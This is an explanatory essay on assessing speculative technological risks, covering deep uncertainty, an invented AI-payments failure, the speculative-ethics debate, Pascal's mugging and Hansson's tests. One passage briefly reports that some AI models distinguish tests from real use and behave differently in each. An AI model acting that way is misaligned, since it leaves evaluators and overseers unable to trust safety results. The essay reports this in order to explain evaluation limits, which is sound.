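# Assessing and governing speculative technological risks

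## What makes a risk speculative, and where ordinary risk practice breaks down

A speculative technological risk is a possible harm that people can describe step by step but that has never happened, often because the technology that would cause it does not yet exist. Twenty years ago many examples came from nanotechnology. Critics worried about implants that could control a person's behaviour and self-replicating machines that might replace the human race. Most current examples come from advanced AI. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts, separates AI dangers that already cause documented harm, such as fraud with AI-generated content, from dangers that remain uncertain but could be severe. The possible loss of human control over a highly capable AI system belongs largely to the second group.

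Companies and governments have to decide what to do about both, and they mostly use the same tool, risk management. In *Risk and uncertainty in the digital ecosystem*, van den Berg (2026) recounts that risk management developed in finance, public health and safety engineering, fields with plenty of past experience to draw on.

### Risk and the risk-management cycle

The word "risk" has several technical meanings, and the philosopher Hansson's *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004) lists five. It can mean an unwanted event (lung cancer is a risk of smoking), the cause of one (smoking is a health risk), or the probability of one (the risk that smoking will shorten a life). In a fourth sense, risk is the probability of an event multiplied by a measure of how bad it would be, and in a fifth, it describes any decision in which the probabilities are known. Professional risk analysts normally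 use the fourth. *Framing Risk* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, uses a definition close to theirs, combining an event's probability with the size of its consequences.

The most widely used international guideline is looser. ISO's *Risk management* (2018), also known as ISO 31000, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", and the effect may be good or bad. Its "likelihood" can be a measured frequency, but it can also be a subjective judgement in general terms. An organisation can therefore follow the guideline faithfully and still have a guess where a reader expects a measurement. (ISO is revising the text; ISS's *ISO/CD 31000*, a page of the Serbian standards institute, shows a committee draft out for study in January 2026.)

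Insurers use "speculative risk" in yet another sense, to mean a gamble that may bring a gain as well as a loss, such as buying shares. Its opposite is "pure" risk, where the only possible outcomes are loss and no loss. A warehouse fire is a pure risk, and it is not speculative in the sense used for future technologies either, because warehouses burn every year.

The usual cycle is easiest to follow in a routine case. Suppose a bank handles a million card payments a month, fraudsters succeed with one in 10,000, and each success costs the bank $100. The bank first sets the scope (which payments it is looking at) and the criteria (how much loss it will accept). It identifies the ways fraud happens, then analyses them by multiplying 100 frauds by $100 to get $10,000 a month, or one cent per payment. It evaluates the risk by comparing that figure with the criteria. If the loss is too high, the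 bank treats the risk, perhaps with a stricter check on foreign purchases, and then monitors whether the fraud rate falls. It communicates with the people affected throughout, keeps records, and repeats the cycle with better figures.

In his 1921 chapter *Meaning of Risk and Uncertainty*, the economist Frank Knight argued that a business that knows the probability of every outcome can estimate its losses across a large number of ventures and treat them as a fixed cost.

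### From known odds to outcomes nobody has imagined

Knight used the word "risk" only for measurable uncertainty, which he called "not in effect an uncertainty at all" (quoted in Econlib's *Risk versus Uncertainty, or Mr. Slate versus Great-Aunt Matilda*). People can sometimes work out the odds in advance, as with dice, or learn them by counting past cases. Other situations are too unlike one another for anyone to group and count, and the uncertainty in them is now called Knightian uncertainty.

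Van den Berg, a professor of cybersecurity governance, turns these distinctions into a scale for digital systems. Events whose odds anyone can calculate exactly are at the left end. Next come subway uncertainties, a term she borrows from three forecasting researchers. A commuter who records her journey times will get a neat bell curve and can predict tomorrow's trip quite well. Coconut uncertainties are at the right end, named after a tourist who plans for everything and dies when a coconut falls on his head. Four factors move an event to the right: more interacting variables, scarcer good data, less realistic simulation, and greater dependence on what people intend. Intentions matter because an attacker who meets a barrier will look for a way round it.

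Events can also move left, towards the simpler end of the scale. Email spam was a hard problem in the 1990s, but its volume gave network operators plenty of data on senders, content and style. Spammers did not change their methods fast enough to stay ahead, and filtering became routine. Van den Berg concludes that risk management works for the simpler half of the scale, but that from about the middle onwards it mostly produces an illusion of control.

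The right-hand end of her spectrum conflates rarity with unmeasurability. She counts both earthquakes and terrorist attacks as coconuts. Yet seismologists can estimate how often a region has large earthquakes, even though they cannot say when the next one will strike, and engineers use those rates to design buildings. Knight thought that unmeasurable uncertainty was common, because most ordinary business decisions involve it. Speculative risks have no record at all, which is a different problem from having a short record.

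Speculative risks may also pose more serious problems than missing probabilities. Hansson (2005), in *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, describes situations in which people do not know what their options are, what the options could lead to, whether they can rely on the experts, or how to value the results. He calls this great uncertainty, though it is more commonly called deep uncertainty. In his example, nanotechnology, critics and enthusiasts were arguing about devices they could describe only by function, because nobody knew what the devices would look like or whether anyone could build them. He observed that both sides saw the uncertainty in each other's predictions but played it down in their own. Risk analysis had little to offer them because its methods were developed for well-defined dangers of well-known technologies.

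| Step | What people know | What they lack | Digital example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known odds | Every outcome and its exact probability | The result of the next try | Guessing a random four-digit PIN at the first attempt: 1 in 10,000 |
| Counted frequencies | A large record of similar cases | A guarantee that the future will resemble the record | Email spam |
| Knightian uncertainty | The outcome, in outline | A usable probability | An attack by a foreign state on one particular company |
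| Deep uncertainty | At least one way in which harm could come about | Probabilities, and also a full list of outcomes or options, or agreement on their value | AI agents at many banks failing together (invented) |
| Unimagined outcomes | Nothing specific | Even a description | The internet, for a planner in 1930 |

The bottom row has no current example because any risk that someone can name belongs in a higher row. An "uncertain risk" is any possible harm whose likelihood or consequences people cannot establish from data. Speculative risks are uncertain risks with a describable mechanism but no recorded instance, and most of them belong in the deep uncertainty row.

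Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, prefers not to call such things risks. The European Union's AI Act sorts AI systems into unacceptable, high, limited and minimal risk, and Fry objects that each label implies a probability that nobody has shown how to calculate. The objection is fair, but Fry also describes the effects of some new AI systems as "unknown unknowns", meaning harms that are unknown as well as incalculable. That term is too strong for a harm that someone can already describe. When the mechanism is known, investigators at least know where to look, even if they don't know the probability.

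The rows are also less fixed than the table suggests. Hansson argues that, strictly speaking, exact odds are known only for textbook dice and coins, and that people who decide "under risk" have usually chosen to simplify an uncertain situation. An expert's figure does not change this, because the expert may be wrong. A precise percentage on an assessment form is therefore weak evidence that anyone has measured the probability. How much simplification is sensible depends on the stakes. Someone who has opened a revolver and found it empty will say that it is unloaded, but will still reasonably object if another person points it at his head and asks to pull the trigger.

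### Unlikely, unproven and badly described

People who dismiss a danger as "speculative" may mean that it is unlikely. This is a claim about the world, and it needs as much support as the claim that the danger is likely. A calculation shows that the event in the first row of the table is unlikely.

Often, though, the critic means only that the danger is unproven. Hansson has a useful hypothetical case here. Three chemicals each reach 1,000 people, and each causes five extra cancers. The first causes a liver cancer that almost never occurs otherwise, so doctors can identify every victim. The second raises leukaemia from 1.0% to 1.5%; statisticians can detect the increase, but nobody can tell which patients owe their illness to the chemical. The third raises lung cancer from 10.0% to 10.5%, and the extra cases disappear into random variation. The harm is the same size each time. NIST makes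 the corresponding point about AI: a failure to measure a risk properly does not imply that the risk is high, or that it is low. (It nonetheless left speculative risks out of its 2024 guidance on generative AI.)

Other dangers are simply badly described. Until someone specifies which systems, which institutions and what would count as destabilised, it makes no sense to ask how likely it is that "AI could destabilise the financial system" or what evidence there is for it, and more research will not help much. The word "could" is a separate difficulty because it encourages what Hansson calls a mere possibility argument, which draws a conclusion about what to do only from the fact that something might happen.

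### An invented payments failure

An invented example, figures included, shows where the cycle starts to go wrong. In this scenario, banks use AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision) to run payments. Within five years, the agents fail at the same time and stop a country's payments for several days, at a cost of $20 billion. Nothing like this has happened.

Identifying the risk is fairly easy, since anyone can write the danger down. Setting the scope is harder, because there is no agreed boundary for what counts. It is unclear whether to include cases where two of the five largest banks stop and the others carry on, where payments arrive late, or where the agents work perfectly but the data centre they run on fails. Two analysts who agree about everything technical could still give very different estimates of likelihood because they have set the boundary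 in different places.

Analysis then has too little data to work with. Payment systems have failed before and left records, but those outages had a different cause, and nobody can say how far the records apply here. One analyst might put the chance at 1 in 100 over the five years, which makes the expected loss $200 million, while a colleague might put it at 1 in 10,000, which makes it $2 million. The first figure would justify a serious programme of backup systems and the second almost no action, and there is no loss data to show which is closer. This also affects evaluation. The bank can compare either figure with its card-fraud losses, but the comparison means little because the fraud losses were counted and the other figure reflects an analyst's preference.

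Treatment is difficult because nobody is clearly responsible for the risk. A bank controls its own agents but not those of its rivals. A central bank may be responsible for the whole payment system but run no agents itself. The company that built the underlying model may not know that it is used to move money, since, as NIST notes, developers often lack information about how others will use their systems. Monitoring is also difficult because banks have a five-year window to prepare for rather than a specific date. A year without incidents could mean that the agents are safe, or equally that the banks have not yet trusted them with much.

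### Why digital technology adds to the difficulty

Some of these problems would arise with any new machine, but digital technology makes them worse, partly because it changes while it is being assessed. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that AI agents could reliably finish some programming tasks that take a person half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier, and that figure is already out of date. Major legislation takes years. Even an assessor who spends eighteen months studying one year's payments agents may find that banks have replaced the software by the time the assessment is finished.

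Testing does not fully make up for the lack of history. Van den Berg points out that a flight simulator reproduces what a pilot needs to practise, but nobody can realistically model the combinations of code, devices and networks that software interacts with after release. General-purpose AI is harder still to test because one model may have many uses, from answering medical questions to writing code. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, developers tuned language models to sound warmer, and the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, while their scores on standard tests stayed about the same. Some models can also distinguish a test from real use and behave differently in each, so a good result before release is weaker evidence of safety than it would be for a bridge.

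Failures can also be shared. Suppose five banks each use an agent with a 1 in 100 chance of failing on a given day (again, invented numbers). If the failures are independent, the chance that all five happen on the same day is 1 in 10 billion. If the banks all use one model and the fault lies in that model, the chance is 1 in 100. Bengio and colleagues report that a small number of models already underlie applications in finance, healthcare and education, and that even models developed separately by different companies may share weaknesses. Buying from two suppliers reduces the risk less than it seems to, and outsiders cannot easily tell how much less.

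Developers hold much of the evidence. They know what data they trained a model on, what went wrong during development and how the model performed in internal tests, and they often run more capable systems in-house than the ones they sell. There are decent reasons for some of this secrecy, such as security and protecting trade secrets. Cybersecurity has a similar problem. According to van den Berg, firms withhold information about attacks because they fear for their reputation or do not trust the recipients. Aviation, by contrast, has a public international database of accidents and near misses that goes back to 1919.

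Governments therefore face what Bengio and colleagues call an evidence dilemma. If they act early on weak evidence, they may lock in a useless or harmful policy, but if they wait for strong evidence, that evidence may come too late. In its first report, published in July, the UN's scientific panel on AI said in almost Hansson's words that governments were making consequential decisions "under great uncertainty" (UN, 2026). Several jurisdictions have begun to require developers to disclose more about their safety practices and to report incidents, which should in time produce records closer to aviation's. These requirements are too new for anyone to know how useful they will be, and incident reports can only describe failures that have already occurred.

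## Whether a danger that may never exist deserves attention

Assessing a speculative risk takes time away from work on harms that are already happening. Philosophers argued during the nanotechnology debates of the 2000s about whether this is a good use of time, and most of their arguments apply to other technologies too.

### The case against speculation

In *If and Then*, Nordmann (2007) criticised fellow ethicists for debating immortality, mind-reading machines and global abundance as if these were about to arrive. He blamed enthusiasts and opponents equally, since both took the same imagined future for granted. He argued that these writers begin with a possibility and then treat it as fact, that they waste scarce ethical concern, and that some of the futures they discuss are unintelligible.

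The slide from "if" to "then" is easiest to see in his example of immortality. Nordmann grants that if people could ever conquer ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. That sentence commits nobody to anything today. In the shortened version, anyone who doubts that research can deliver immortality within a relevant period is complicit in murder, so everyone has a duty to support the research, however unlikely it is to succeed. The question of whether the treatment will ever exist has dropped out. (Nordmann quotes a longevity campaigner who saw no difference between medicine and defeating ageing, but he does not show that anyone has made the whole argument.)

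A forecast can also hide the "if." In 2002, people with total paralysis could use a brain–computer interface to spell at 2 bits a minute, and four years later they could manage 40 bits, or about five letters. The draft minutes of a workshop suggested that, at a similar rate of progress, such devices might match natural speech by 2020. "Similar" could mean growth by a constant factor or by a constant amount, and two measurements cannot settle which is right. If the speed kept multiplying by 20 every four years, users would reach 2,000 letters a minute by 2014, far faster than normal speech. If it rose by the same number of bits each year, they would be spelling about 22 letters a minute in 2020.

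Nordmann accepts some claims about the future. With global warming, he points out, people first satisfied themselves that the trend was real, without assuming any new inventions, and then looked for ways to slow it. Taking the same approach to the hypothetical payments failure would mean first asking whether banks are handing control of payments to AI agents, which can be checked now.

Nordmann's charge of unintelligibility rests on the claim that people cannot imagine themselves as something other than they are, so they have no standpoint from which to judge a radically improved human being. In his view, someone can sensibly wish to play the piano like Glenn Gould, because practice is a familiar route to it, but nobody can say whether humanity would be better off if more people were like Gandhi. Even if he is right, the argument counts only against plans to remake human nature. It does not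 apply to most feared harms, such as payments stopping for three days, because everyone understands what they would mean.

The complaint about scarcity has lasted longest. Nordmann and Rip (2009) made it central to their "plea for less speculation" in *Mind the gap revisited*. Three researchers in Toronto had warned in 2003 that the ethics of nanotechnology was lagging behind the science. Six years later the field had its own journal, at least ten books and more than 100 papers and reports, but Nordmann and Rip thought most of this work was too futuristic. Ethicists were discussing mental privacy, although no machine could read thoughts, while paying little attention to deep-brain stimulation, which helps patients with Parkinson's disease but can alter their moods and personalities.

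Futuristic worries can also harm ordinary research. *Speculative Ethics* (King, Whitaker and Jones, 2011) gives the example of "grey goo", a scenario from 1986 in which self-replicating nanomachines consume the world. By 2004 its inventor, Eric Drexler, was complaining that the fear interfered with current research, and he had accepted that nanoscale manufacturing did not need self-replicating machines.

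The extent to which speculation crowds out present concerns is an empirical question, and Nordmann and Rip offer cases rather than measurements. Experimenters have since tested the claim for AI. Hansson later made the same complaint about the ethics of brain science in *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?*, though he allows that far-fetched examples are useful in basic moral philosophy if the principles being tested are meant to hold even in extreme circumstances.

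The argument also depends on someone being able to tell which futures are incredible. Nordmann objected, for example, to an essay in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom said people should consider the possibility of human-level AI by 2050, because the assumption that it would not arrive by then was a big one and could prove false. Nordmann was right that failing to rule something out does not make it likely. But he also treated the prospect as incredible, and two decades of progress in AI have made that look like a poor judgement.

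Nordmann supported studying speculative claims about technology, but objected to debating the consequences before anyone had checked the claims. The physicist Richard Jones reports in *Against nanoethics* that Nordmann wanted a scientific academy to investigate whether molecular manufacturing was a real possibility, and a committee of historians and statisticians to check the claim that technology grows exponentially.

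### Roache's reply

The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied in 2008 only to Nordmann's charge that speculation wastes ethical concern, which is scarce. She set aside his worries that speculation makes remote futures seem more likely than they are and that it raises unintelligible questions. She thought neither worry made a compelling case by itself, and she doubted that the problem of unintelligibility existed at all. She called speculation a red herring in the debate about scarce ethical concern, and argued that the value at stake should guide attention, whether the issue is current or distant. On this view, debating a present-day problem can also waste time if little of value depends on it.

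King and colleagues reconstruct her argument in three steps. Some speculative possibilities may bring great harm or great good. People need ethical analysis to identify them, so that they can avoid the harm and pursue the good. They therefore ought to consider future possibilities. King and colleagues reply that only some possibilities matter, and that to find those few, ethicists would have to evaluate infinitely many.

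Roache used examples to argue that people rightly take improbable outcomes seriously. One was a lawsuit to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, in case it made a black hole that destroyed the Earth. King and colleagues answer that the lawsuit shows only that the plaintiffs took the threat seriously, not that they were right to.

Roache's case of a child lost in a cave is harder to dismiss, since most people think rescuers should try even when they will probably fail. King and colleagues extend the case to several children lost in different caves, with too few rescuers to search for them all, and argue that the team should not start with the child it is least likely to save. Roache also offered total antibiotic resistance as a future problem that people focused on the present would miss, but resistant bacteria were already making infections deadlier when she wrote.

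King and colleagues eventually accept that it is legitimate to consider speculative possibilities, provided they are weighed against present problems using realistic estimates of harms, benefits and likelihood. This position is sensible, and it greatly weakens their own objection about infinitely many possibilities, because an assessor can drop most ideas after a few minutes' thought and properly evaluate only the rest.

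### Five arguments for looking early

The simplest argument for studying a danger that may never exist is that a large loss, such as $20 billion, can deserve attention even if it is unlikely. But if nobody could prevent a disaster, soften it or prepare for it, studying it would achieve nothing, no matter how bad it was.

Some harms are also irreversible. Engineers normally learn from failures and do better next time, but some failures allow no second attempt. If bacteria became resistant to every antibiotic, doctors could not make the old drugs work again by trying harder. A failed payments system, by contrast, can restart after a few days, although some firms that went bankrupt in the meantime would not return. Anyone who argues that a danger deserves attention because it is irreversible needs to say which step in the scenario nobody could undo, because a very expensive harm is not necessarily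 permanent.

Another argument concerns lead time. *Speculating about technology in ethics*, a post on an Oxford blog about practical ethics, argues that analysis is most useful in advance because policy should not lag behind the technology. Suppose banks need three years to build a manual fallback for payments, and clear warning signs will appear one year before the agents fail. Banks that wait for the signs will be two years late. This argument holds only when the safeguard takes longer to build than the warning lasts. If banks could install the fallback in a month, they could reasonably wait. The post concedes that even engineers can know only so much about how an emerging technology will work. A safeguard against the wrong mechanism may be useless.

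Early study may also require few resources. In a 2007 book on nanoethics, the editors suggested that raising irrelevant concerns does less harm than being unprepared. Nordmann and Rip object that this ignores what else the same people could have done. The argument therefore depends on early study requiring few resources even after counting the work it displaces.

The Human Genome Project suggests that early study can be useful even when the forecast behind it is wrong. The project spent 5% of its budget on ethical, legal and social questions, such as whether employers and insurers could use genetic information. Its leader's 1999 forecast of personalised medicine by 2010 was much too optimistic, yet King and colleagues judge that the early work helped lawmakers and professional bodies prepare suitable rules. *Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines*, which deals mainly with computing,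 adds that speculative thinking can reveal values and questions that would otherwise go unnoticed.

Ignoring a danger is also a decision. *The Epistemic Risk of Risk* (2026) expresses this idea in formal logic: if something is a real risk for an organisation, it is also a risk that the thing is true and the organisation fails to recognise it. A companion principle requires the organisation to have some way to recognise a real risk, such as modelling or escalation to senior staff. Both principles start from a real risk, but nobody knows whether a speculative risk is real. Assessors also rightly ignore thousands of absurd dangers every day. The argument shows that inaction is not neutral, but it doesn't help assessors choose between dangers.

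### Studying a danger and restricting a technology

These arguments support studying a danger, and it takes a good deal more to justify restricting a technology. A study costs some salaries and some attention. A restriction can cost everything useful that the technology would have done, which for payments agents might include catching fraud. Supporters of a restriction need to show that the danger is serious enough to justify that loss, that the restriction would reduce it, and that no cheaper safeguard would do. (The precautionary principle, a family of rules for acting without full proof of harm, bears mainly on this second decision.)

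King and colleagues discuss what the philosopher Stephen Stich named a "Doomsday Argument", which would prohibit any activity with a non-zero chance of causing an immense catastrophe. The argument would ban all chemical synthesis, because a newly synthesised chemical might conceivably start a reaction that destroys the ozone layer. That possibility is a ridiculous reason for a ban, but it may justify a chemist spending an afternoon checking how a new compound reacts with ozone.

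The same distinction explains why people who disagree about regulation can agree about research. *Dark Speculation* (2025), a paper on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day), points out that firms and regulators will need assessments of possible harm whether regulation is extensive or light.

An opinion piece from the Oxford Martin School goes further and says that the more someone has to speculate about a technology's features, the more theoretical the inquiry should stay. That is a good rule for detailed safety standards, but it is too strict for modest practical advice. Keeping the old payments software working for another year, for example, requires very little knowledge of how the new software might fail.

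Publicly studying a technology's dangers can discourage people from using it, as a restriction would. A central bank that announces an inquiry into payments agents may frighten customers away from them, much as fear of grey goo damaged the reputation of nanotechnology. The central bank should count this harm against the study.

### A screening rule

The arguments above combine into a simple rule. An organisation should study a danger if

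*chance that the study changes a decision × value of the better decision > cost of the study.*

Suppose a central bank puts the chance of the invented payments failure at 1 in 10,000 and therefore plans no fallback. A $500,000 study might show that the true chance is 1 in 100, which would make the expected loss $200 million. Banks would then spend $30 million on a fallback that halves the expected loss, for a net benefit of $70 million. If there is a 5% chance that the study shows this and the banks act on it, the study is worth $3.5 million, or seven times its cost.

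For a speculative risk, the figures on the left of the rule, including the 5% chance, are judgements, however carefully people make them. But the central bank does not have to defend 5%. The study breaks even if the chance of changing the decision is about 0.7%, so the bank only has to consider whether the chance is clearly above or below that. If the answer is unclear, it can pay for a week's reading before it commits to the full study.

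Under the same rule, some studies are not worth doing. If the banks have already agreed to build the fallback, or would refuse to build it whatever the findings, the study cannot change that decision and is worth nothing by this measure, even with $20 billion at stake. Nordmann's point about scarcity affects the study's cost. If the same specialists could work on card fraud instead and save the banks $4 million, the study costs at least that much in lost savings, and $3.5 million is no longer enough to justify it.

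A bad study can also make a decision worse. If the chance of failure really is 1 in 10,000 and the study raises a false alarm, the banks will spend $30 million to avoid an expected loss of $1 million. A careful calculation subtracts the probability of that mistake multiplied by the $29 million it would waste.

### Pascal's mugging

The screening rule has no upper limit on the value of a decision, so anyone who describes a large enough disaster can make almost any study look worthwhile. In *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers to kill a number of people too large to write out in ordinary digits. The threat is almost certainly empty, but the number of victims is so large that multiplying it by a tiny probability still gives an expected loss that outweighs every ordinary consideration.

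Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, uses manageable numbers and replaces the threat with a promise. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet, whose contents are worth one happy day to Pascal. In return, the mugger offers to use magic to give him an extra 1,000 quadrillion happy days. Pascal thinks there is a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger can and will do this. The expected gain is therefore 100 happy days in exchange for one, so Pascal hands over the wallet. Every quantity is finite, so he cannot reject the argument on the grounds that infinity is confusing.

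Pascal could have chosen a smaller probability, but Yudkowsky points out that the mugger can always name a bigger number. In one standard formal approach, each extra bit needed to describe a hypothesis halves its initial probability, so 20 extra bits divide it by about a million. But a few symbols can describe a number with more digits than there are atoms in the observable universe, so the claimed stakes can grow much faster than the probability shrinks.

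Decision theorists call accepting the mugger's reasoning "fanaticism". Barrett (2024), in *In Defence of Moderation*, calls a theory fanatical if it always prefers a tiny chance of a large enough finite gain to any certain, finite one. In his example, a donor can save 1,000 lives for certain or fund research with a one in a billion billion chance of producing a billion billion billion happy lives. The research has a million times the expected value, although it will almost certainly achieve nothing. Barrett adds that, under some widely accepted assumptions, a fanatic must also prefer any chance of infinite value to any finite good, and would have to spend all available effort pursuing such chances.

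One answer is to treat sufficiently small probabilities as zero, but it is hard to decide what to count as a single probability. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates very roughly that someone who crosses a road once without looking has an 8 in a million chance of injury. A person who ignores all risks below 1 in 100,000 would never look. By the same estimate, crossing this way every day for 70 years carries nearly a one in five chance of injury.

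Background chances also cause a problem for discounting. If the wonderful future in Barrett's example already has a 1% chance of happening without the donor, the research raises the total chance to very slightly more than 1%. That is well above any sensible threshold, so a rule that discounts tiny total chances no longer excludes the research. Barrett prefers to discount tiny chances of making a difference. This solves the problem, but the road-crosser still faces a tiny chance each time.

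A second answer is to put a ceiling on value, or on how much value counts in a decision, so that no promise or threat can be large enough. Additional lives then count for less and less as the total approaches the ceiling, which many people find morally arbitrary. The ceiling can also give strange results when nothing improbable is involved. Under such a ceiling, if 1,000 extra lives bring the world close enough to the limit, a donor should save them for certain rather than take a 90% chance of a billion billion billion lives. In another of Barrett's cases, the donor should prefer a minute chance of adding one life to a nearly empty world over the near certainty of adding 10<sup>60</sup> lives to a populated one.

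The remaining main answer is to assign a claim a lower starting probability as its stakes rise. In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky (2013) credits the economist Robin Hanson with a reason for this: very few people can ever decide the fate of a huge number of others, so anyone who seems to be in that position should doubt it. This gives the victim a reason to refuse the mugger, but in its simple form it also stops any evidence from changing the victim's mind. Yudkowsky imagines the mugger tearing open the sky to prove his powers and the victim replying that no possible observation could be enough. The victim would also have to reject a well-supported theory of physics if it implied that humanity could have a large enough number of descendants.

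Yudkowsky saw no better candidate than combining a penalty of this kind with the complexity penalty, though he found the result unsatisfying. *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness?*, a forum post defending the approach, acknowledges that following it would still mean taking some long-shot gambles.

Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, try to preserve classical decision theory with a "many muggers" answer. They argue that for every tiny chance of a vast reward for paying, there may be similar chances of a reward for refusing. Barrett is sceptical of the related reply to Pascal's original wager about God, because it would be suspiciously convenient if the chances on each side always cancelled exactly.

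### Why ordinary small probabilities are different

None of this is a reason to dismiss a danger with a probability of 1% or more. The mugger's case depends on both a minute probability and astronomical stakes. In the payments example, a 1% probability means an expected loss of $200 million, which a finance ministry can weigh against other spending. The stakes are not large enough to outweigh everything else, and no plausible threshold for ignoring probabilities is anywhere near 1 in 100.

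Societies routinely act on very small chances of disaster. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* puts the chance of an engine failure on a typical airline flight at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000, and the chance that it leads to a fatal crash at below one in a million. Pilots still train for engine failures. The essay puts the chance of a planet-killing asteroid at between one in a million and one in 10 million per century, and astronomers still search for them. It suggests one in a million as a cautious threshold above which the Pascal's mugging objection doesn't apply. Critics may still say that asteroid searches are poor value, but they then have to argue about costs and benefits.

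Yudkowsky, who coined the term "Pascal's mugging", regrets that people apply it to any proposal with high stakes, as though high stakes implied a low probability. He points out that Pascal's original wager fails because of its low probability.

A difficulty remains for individuals. Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* describes a mugger who relies on plausible facts about the long-term future, and the minute chance that an everyday act will alter it, instead of magic. A single bank employee may likewise have almost no chance of preventing a national payments failure, even if the failure itself is fairly likely. Voters and safety inspectors are in a similar position, and the usual reply is to judge the whole programme instead of each person's share. A central bank can ask whether $30 million of backup systems would reduce the danger enough to justify the expense, and decide separately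 how many people it needs to build them.

The 1% figure also needs a basis. One reader, commenting on the essay about small probabilities, proposes distrusting those without solid support, which could easily be wrong by many orders of magnitude. By that standard, a one-in-a-trillion estimate based on good asteroid data may deserve more trust than a 1% estimate that an analyst wrote down because the danger was conceivable.

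## Testing arguments that rest on mere possibility

An analyst who cannot defend 1% or any other figure may still argue that payments agents could fail together and that banks should therefore not use them. This is a mere possibility argument, and Hansson sets out two versions of it. In the negative version, A can lead to B, B is bad, and so nobody should do A. In the positive version, B is good, and so somebody should do A. If A is developing nanotechnology, B might be a new means of mind control in a negative argument, or a device that clears blocked arteries in a positive one.

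Sometimes the speaker has better evidence than the word "can" suggests. In a dialogue Hansson invented, one person advises another to stop smoking because cigarettes can kill. The smoker replies that newspapers have lately called eggs, meat and milk deadly too, and nobody can give up everything. The adviser explains that about half of smokers die early because of smoking, while the dangers of the foods are quite uncertain. A useful first question is therefore whether the speaker has a probability to offer. The rest of Hansson's method is for cases where nobody has one.

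### When a bare possibility is enough

A mere possibility can be a good reason to act. Hansson imagines a visitor to an arms factory who picks up a newly finished pistol, puts it to his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun. Somebody tells him to stop because the pistol could be loaded. Nobody has any reason to think it is, but he should still listen, because he loses nothing of value by putting the pistol down and doing so could not lead to a comparable disaster.

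Hansson contrasts this with a proposal to stop research on nanodevices that carry drugs to a diseased organ, because the devices might prove toxic after many years of use. But they might also cure diseases better than existing treatments do, so stopping the research could lead to avoidable deaths.

### Why possibilities need sorting

Anyone can produce an unlimited number of these arguments. Almost any action could start a social conflict that ends in war, and so could a decision not to act. *The Epistemology of Technological Risk* (Hansson 2005) gives the example of a second bridge between Sweden and Denmark. Building it might lead to nuclear war through some unforeseeable chain of events, but so might a decision not to build it. Nobody has a reason to think either chain more probable, so planners can ignore both.

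People also reason from a poor sample of the possibilities. They may consider only those already proposed, or pick those that support what they already believe. *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?* warns that the selection is especially likely to be biased when rich or passionate groups campaign on only one side.

But a specific risk can merit attention even though countless others are possible. When critics feared that the Large Hadron Collider would create a black hole, the physicist Nima Arkani-Hamed said there was also a minuscule probability that it would make dragons that would eat everyone. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) calls this reply fallacious. Quantum mechanics gives even absurd events some chance of happening, such as a pen falling through a table, so a defender of tobacco could dismiss the risk of cancer in the same way. The critics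 were worried about a mechanism that depended on what was new about the collider, and nobody had proposed a mechanism for dragons.

### The test of alternative effects

Hansson offers two tests for deciding which possibilities are relevant. In the test of alternative effects, an assessor looks for an opposite result of the same technology. A warning that a technology could cause a harm fails if the technology could also bring a benefit that is at least as plausible as the harm and at least as urgent to achieve as the harm is to avoid. The assessor tests a hopeful argument in the same way, by looking for a harm.

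One argument against nanotechnology was that it might produce insect-sized flying robots that armies could use in attacks. Hansson replies that armies could equally use them to gather intelligence, and that war may become less likely if rival states can watch each other reliably. A critic might answer that terrorists could also attack with the robots, and a defender might respond that the robots would make it harder for terrorists to hide. Hansson does not settle the dispute, but the exchange shows that each side relies on an assumption military historians can investigate. The critic assumes that better weapons make war more likely or more destructive, and the defender assumes that better intelligence makes it less likely.

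Hansson says in a note that if the harm and the benefit are equally urgent, the argument against A fails but nothing follows in A's favour. This corrects his scheme, which ends with the conclusion that A should go ahead. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* accepts that a small chance of saving many future lives can offset a small chance of catastrophe, but adds that no comparison of costs and benefits could show that the risk is negligible.

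### The test of alternative causes

In the test of alternative causes, an assessor considers whether the harm would be just as plausible without the technology. If so, the harm is not a reason to avoid that technology. Hansson's example is the "nano divide", a feared gap between people with access to nanotechnology and people without it. The world already has such gaps in sanitation, food technology and medicine. Any useful new technology would probably create another, including those that would get more funding if nanotechnology got less. The nano divide is therefore not a reason to stop nanotechnology in particular, though inequality may still be a serious problem.

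The same test can also undermine arguments from possible benefits. Some supporters of nanotechnology said it could make desalination cheap. Hansson replies that nobody knew which technology, if any, could achieve this, and that it might be biotechnology. The prospect was perhaps a reason to fund research in general, but not nanotechnology in particular without a credible outline of how nanotechnology would achieve it.

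### The five-step procedure

In 2011 Hansson made the two tests the third step of a five-step procedure. An assessor first searches for possibilities that point in different directions, then checks them against the science. After applying the two tests, the assessor judges how serious the remaining possibilities are, and finally imagines looking back on the decision from several different futures.

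A scientific check can make a possibility more specific or rule it out. In 1969 a letter in *Nature* warned against producing polywater, a supposed new form of water that might turn all the natural water on Earth into more of itself. Researchers soon showed that polywater did not exist. Hansson points out that they might never have learned this if everyone had obeyed the warning, because nobody would have tried to repeat the original experiments.

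*Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?* describes two checks on the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism. Researchers compared vaccinated and unvaccinated people and found no difference, and nobody could suggest a plausible mechanism. For a speculative risk, researchers can check only for a plausible mechanism, because no one has lived with the technology yet.

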